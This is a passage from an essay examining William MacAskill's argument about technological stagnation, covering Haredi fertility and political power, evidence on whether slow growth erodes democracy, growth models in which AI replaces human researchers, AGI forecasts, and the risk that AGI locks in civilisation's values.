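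Even this defeat did not end Haredi influence. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats, the opposition bloc 48 and the Arab parties 19, so no bloc had a majority. By early December, United Torah Judaism, the other main Haredi party, was negotiating a new exemption with Yashar, a party led by the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot. Israel National News' *How a draft exemption for haredi yeshiva students will become law* (2026) describes the terms as still emerging. Haredi power evidently depends more on whether other parties need Haredi seats to form a coalition than on the birth rate. It also lags behind the Haredi share of the population, because so many Haredim are too young to vote.

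The Haredi parties have used much of this power to protect their own way of life rather than to convert other Israelis, but that could change as they grow. A Pew Research Center survey from 2014–15 found that 89 percent of Haredim would put religious law ahead of democratic principles when the two conflict, while 89 percent of secular Jews would put democratic principles first. The divide is weaker on other political questions. Haredim placed themselves on the left-right scale much as the moderately traditional Masortim did, and were less right-wing than the religious Zionists. A Haredi majority might therefore change the basis of Israeli law without moving every policy in the same direction.

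A threatened majority might also act against high-fertility groups before they grow large enough to change society's values. Hanson fears that secular societies will tolerate insular groups only while they are small, and notes that the Amish owe their American legal protections to court rulings that could easily have been decided differently. Israel's demand that the Haredim serve in the military gives some support to this fear, although the state is not trying to abolish Haredi life.

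### Would the result be worse?

Stagnation could itself make values worse, even without high-fertility groups. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, fair and democratic. People judge how well they are doing against their own past and against those around them. Rising incomes let most people feel they are getting ahead, so they mind less if others do too, but when incomes stall, one person can get ahead only by overtaking another. In the United States, Friedman links the weak growth of the 1880s and early 1890s to the spread of segregation, and the boom after the Second World War to civil rights. He treats the Great Depression, which brought the New Deal, as an exception.

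It is a large exception, and later research gives only partial support. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in twenty democracies since 1870 and found that the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 percent after financial crises. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect, which suggests that sudden crises matter more than slow growth. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990, shrinking economies endangered democracy mainly in poor countries. No democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in the mid-1970s.

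Democracy can weaken even in a wealthy country, as it did in Hungary in the 2010s while the economy was growing. But Japan has stayed democratic through more than thirty years of slow growth. The evidence suggests that stagnation would be most dangerous to democracy where people were still poor when growth stopped. That evidence covers decades at most, and nobody has observed a rich world go several centuries without growth.

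The end of stagnation might improve the outcome. Restarting technological progress takes people who question accepted ideas, so the least curious insular groups would be unlikely to manage it. Hanson's interviewer similarly says that truth-seeking is useful enough for people to keep it, but Hanson expects them to discard it once innovation fades and they are again competing for bare subsistence. He also thinks these groups hold together by making their beliefs feel like something nobody chose, which is poor training for research.

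This weakens the worry, but only for some values. Roughly one person in a thousand is a researcher today, so a civilisation could restart growth by tolerating a small class of scientists while discouraging everyone else from asking questions. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists without free elections, and Britain industrialised when no women and few men could vote for Parliament. Growth would select for technical inquiry and enough openness to support it, but much less strongly for democracy or women's equality.

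Hanson's interviewer also asks what would be so bad about an Amish future. Amish life seems decent enough, and many open-minded people descend from strict, insular groups such as the Puritans. Nearly every past society would have been appalled by some modern values, so our alarm at our successors may only reflect loyalty to our own time. Hanson mourns the culture he expects to disappear, but feels he ought to respect the groups that will outlast it. However, survival is a poor measure of moral worth, since slavery lasted for thousands of years.

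MacAskill doesn't take present values as the standard either. In *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that earlier generations accepted terrible practices without seeing anything wrong, and that we are probably making serious mistakes too. He also argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, so a civilisation that lost such gains might never recover them. He wants a "morally exploratory world", where different ways of life coexist and people can find and correct their mistakes.

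By that standard, the problem with an insular group is more that its members find it hard to compare their beliefs with others than what those beliefs are. Some members leave, but the group depends on most of its children not wanting to. This is a reason to worry about such a group growing to include almost everyone, but not to object to the Amish or Haredim today, who as minorities add to the variety that MacAskill wants to keep.

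## Would AI end the stagnation first?

A small group needs many generations to become a majority, so MacAskill's worry about values depends on stagnation lasting that long. AGI could end the stagnation sooner by doing the research that a shrinking population can't. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's book, Wolfendale notes that progress depends on population "at least until discovery can be automated".

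### How AI could replace missing researchers

MacAskill describes two ways AI could raise growth. The first is that AI could do the work of employees, an idea he traces to the economist William Nordhaus in the notes to What We Owe The Future. Extra machines normally add less and less to output because there are only so many people to use them. If AI can do their jobs, a company can double its workers along with its machines and roughly double its output. It can then spend part of the proceeds on more of both, without waiting twenty years for new workers to grow up.

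AI could also do the research itself. The book's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and made its breakthrough decades before many biologists expected one. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that automated research might produce thousands of years of technological progress in a single lifetime.

In the growth model behind the stagnation argument, research effort counts the same whether people or computers supply it. Once AI does most of the research, the rule becomes

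long-run growth of technology = growth of AI research effort ÷ β

If AI research effort grows by 10 percent a year, technology eventually grows by about 5 percent a year when β is 2, or about 3 percent when β is 3, even if the human population shrinks the whole time.

AI could also prevent stagnation without making progress any faster than it is now. Suppose human research effort falls by 1 percent a year and β is 2. To keep technology growing at its initial rate of 1 percent a year, total research effort must grow by 2 percent a year. After a century, AI would have to supply about 95 percent of that effort.

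Better technology can also improve AI, which then does more research. If every 1 percent improvement in technology raises research effort by k percent, growth accelerates when k is greater than β and fades when k is smaller. Small differences in these numbers can therefore determine whether growth explodes or stalls. GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* draws a similar contrast, in which automated innovation could make growth accelerate without limit, but a similar model with a falling population does not lead to this good outcome.

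### What if some research still needs people?

All this assumes that AI can replace human researchers completely. In his notes, MacAskill quotes the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who warn that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

If a ten-month research project includes one month of laboratory work that AI can't speed up, and AI does the other nine months' work a hundred times faster, the project takes about 1.09 months. That makes research roughly nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster.

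In the growth model, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort from AI only delays stagnation. Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year, β is 2 and the number of human researchers has stopped rising. Without AI, growth falls below 0.5 percent after 50 years. With the tenfold increase, growth jumps to 10 percent but still falls below 0.5 percent after 95 years. After 450 years, growth is about 0.1 percent in both cases, though technology is three times as advanced with AI.

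Recent economic models of AGI are more optimistic. They distinguish bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from accessory work, which the economy can grow without. In these models, AI takes over all the bottleneck work as computing becomes more plentiful, and output then grows in proportion to computing power. People might still do some accessory work, such as performing live music, without slowing growth. However, the models assume that AGI can do every economically valuable task if it has enough computing power. They describe growth after the last bottleneck has gone, so they can't be used to estimate how difficult it will be to remove that bottleneck.

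### How MacAskill's forecast changed

In 2022 MacAskill thought AGI could plausibly come soon, with perhaps a 10 percent chance by 2036 and 50 percent by 2050, but he noted that forecasters disagreed widely. Tom Davidson, who compared AGI with other ambitious technological goals, put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 5 to 35 percent, with a central estimate of 20 percent. Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI systems with biological brains, thought she might put the chance of a similar milestone anywhere from 60 to 90 percent. Surveys of experts suggested at least a 25 percent chance that AGI was more than a century away.

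A world with AGI would not be stagnating, so these forecasts limit how likely stagnation in 2100 can be. The limit is between 10 and 40 percent on Cotra's range and 80 percent on Davidson's central estimate. Much of the disagreement about stagnation therefore comes from disagreement about AI.

*Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, a later part of Schliesser's series on the book, criticises MacAskill for turning uncertainty about AI into suspiciously precise estimates, such as his claim that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AGI within fifty years below 10 percent. The criticism has some force, because Davidson's range starts at 5 percent for the whole period to 2100.

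MacAskill now takes early AGI much more seriously. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he now worked on "AGI preparedness", which he does at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to AI more capable than people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and they see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade.

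*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises nearly the opposite concern to the stagnation chapter, that technology will advance faster than institutions can cope with. It lists new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that use AI to hold power, and races to seize resources in space, and argues that people can't always leave such problems for later AI systems to solve. Stagnation could still happen if this forecast is wrong, but MacAskill no longer spends his time preparing for it.

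### How far high-fertility groups would get

If AGI arrives soon, even the fastest-growing groups will still be tiny. The table shows the faster-growing group from the earlier illustration, which starts with 2 million people. It assumes that no children leave the group.

| Years until AGI arrives | Group's share of humanity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 50 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 16% |
| 187 | 50% |

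A group with 3 children per woman and 80 percent retention would take more than five centuries to reach parity. AGI could arrive a hundred years later than MacAskill now thinks likely and still come before any such group made up much of the population.

The retrospective on Kaufmann's book applies this reasoning to birth rates in general. If AI transforms the world within a decade or two, today's babies will have little influence before then, so current birth rates hardly matter. They matter much more if AI takes longer, or if it doesn't settle the world's course when it comes.

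Hanson's forecast has an exception for AI too, but in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* he limits it to "full AGI". "Full" matters because AI that still needed a steady supply of human researchers could postpone the decline without preventing it. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* goes further than Hanson, claiming that without advanced AI civilisation would stagnate forever. MacAskill disagrees because he expects some culture to restart growth eventually, even without AGI.

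The longtermist critics who put the chance of stagnation at 5 to 20 percent have another reason to give birth rates less weight. They expect people to eventually create artificial people, perhaps by simulating human minds on computers. Artificial people could be copied easily and might never die, so their numbers would depend little on earlier birth rates. The critics give this technology a better than even chance of arriving within a thousand years, and conclude that changes in biological birth rates will probably affect population size for no more than a few centuries.

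That is a good argument about population size but a weaker one about values. Somebody has to decide what the first artificial people will be like, and a high-fertility group might be in charge by then. If a 50 percent chance were spread evenly over a thousand years, the chance of artificial people within 190 years, when the fastest-growing group in the illustration reaches parity, would be only about 12 percent. The critics may well expect artificial people sooner, but their stated estimate leaves plenty of time for a demographic takeover.

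### Whose values would AGI preserve?

AGI might end the stagnation and also make it possible to lock in civilisation's values permanently. *AGI and Lock-In*, a report listed in What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials*, argues that AGI could preserve detailed descriptions of values perfectly and run institutions that would pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and the next generation has its own ideas. MacAskill's notes quote Alan Turing's 1951 observation that "there would be no question of the machines dying".

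This makes the timing of AGI important for more than its effect on growth. If AGI arrives within ten years, the Amish and Haredim's numbers will give them almost no influence. If it arrives after two centuries of stagnation, one of the fastest-growing groups might be a majority, and its values could last far longer than they would without AGI.

MacAskill now worries about a much smaller group, a handful of AI companies. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expected AI to take over essentially the whole economy and people to hand it more and more of their decisions. These companies currently shape how AI makes those decisions, and he compares their task to choosing the personality of the entire world's workforce. A company could give millions of AI workers the same dispositions at once, which no religious community could do with its children.

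He doesn't want companies to use this power to teach everyone a particular moral theory. He would prefer AI that helps people reflect on their own values, with some broad, uncontroversial concern for others. That fits the morally exploratory world he described in 2022, although it leaves companies to decide which concerns are uncontroversial.

MacAskill's later work also keeps the book's emphasis on the quality of the future. *Better Futures* gives an example in which civilisation has an 80 percent chance of surviving but, if it survives, would achieve only 10 percent of the best feasible future's value. Guaranteeing survival would add 2 percentage points of expected value (0.2 × 10). Making a surviving civilisation as good as possible would add 72 (0.8 × 90), or 36 times as much. The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 percent, but it explains why he could stop worrying about stagnation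 and still worry about lock-in.

AGI without lock-in wouldn't necessarily stop high-fertility groups from growing. In the recent economic models, average wages are higher after AGI than before it, so large families might become easier to afford. But almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computers, and labour's share falls towards zero. A large community with few computers might then have many votes but very little economic power.

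Lock-in could also come before AI can end stagnation. MacAskill's case that stagnation would eventually end assumes otherwise. But elsewhere in the notes to What We Owe The Future, he accepts that AI might make lock-in possible while it still lacked important abilities, such as handling physical objects. Such AI might help a government enforce its beliefs indefinitely while research still depended on a shrinking number of people to do experiments. If that government also suppressed any culture that might restart growth, MacAskill would lose his main reason for expecting the stagnation to end.
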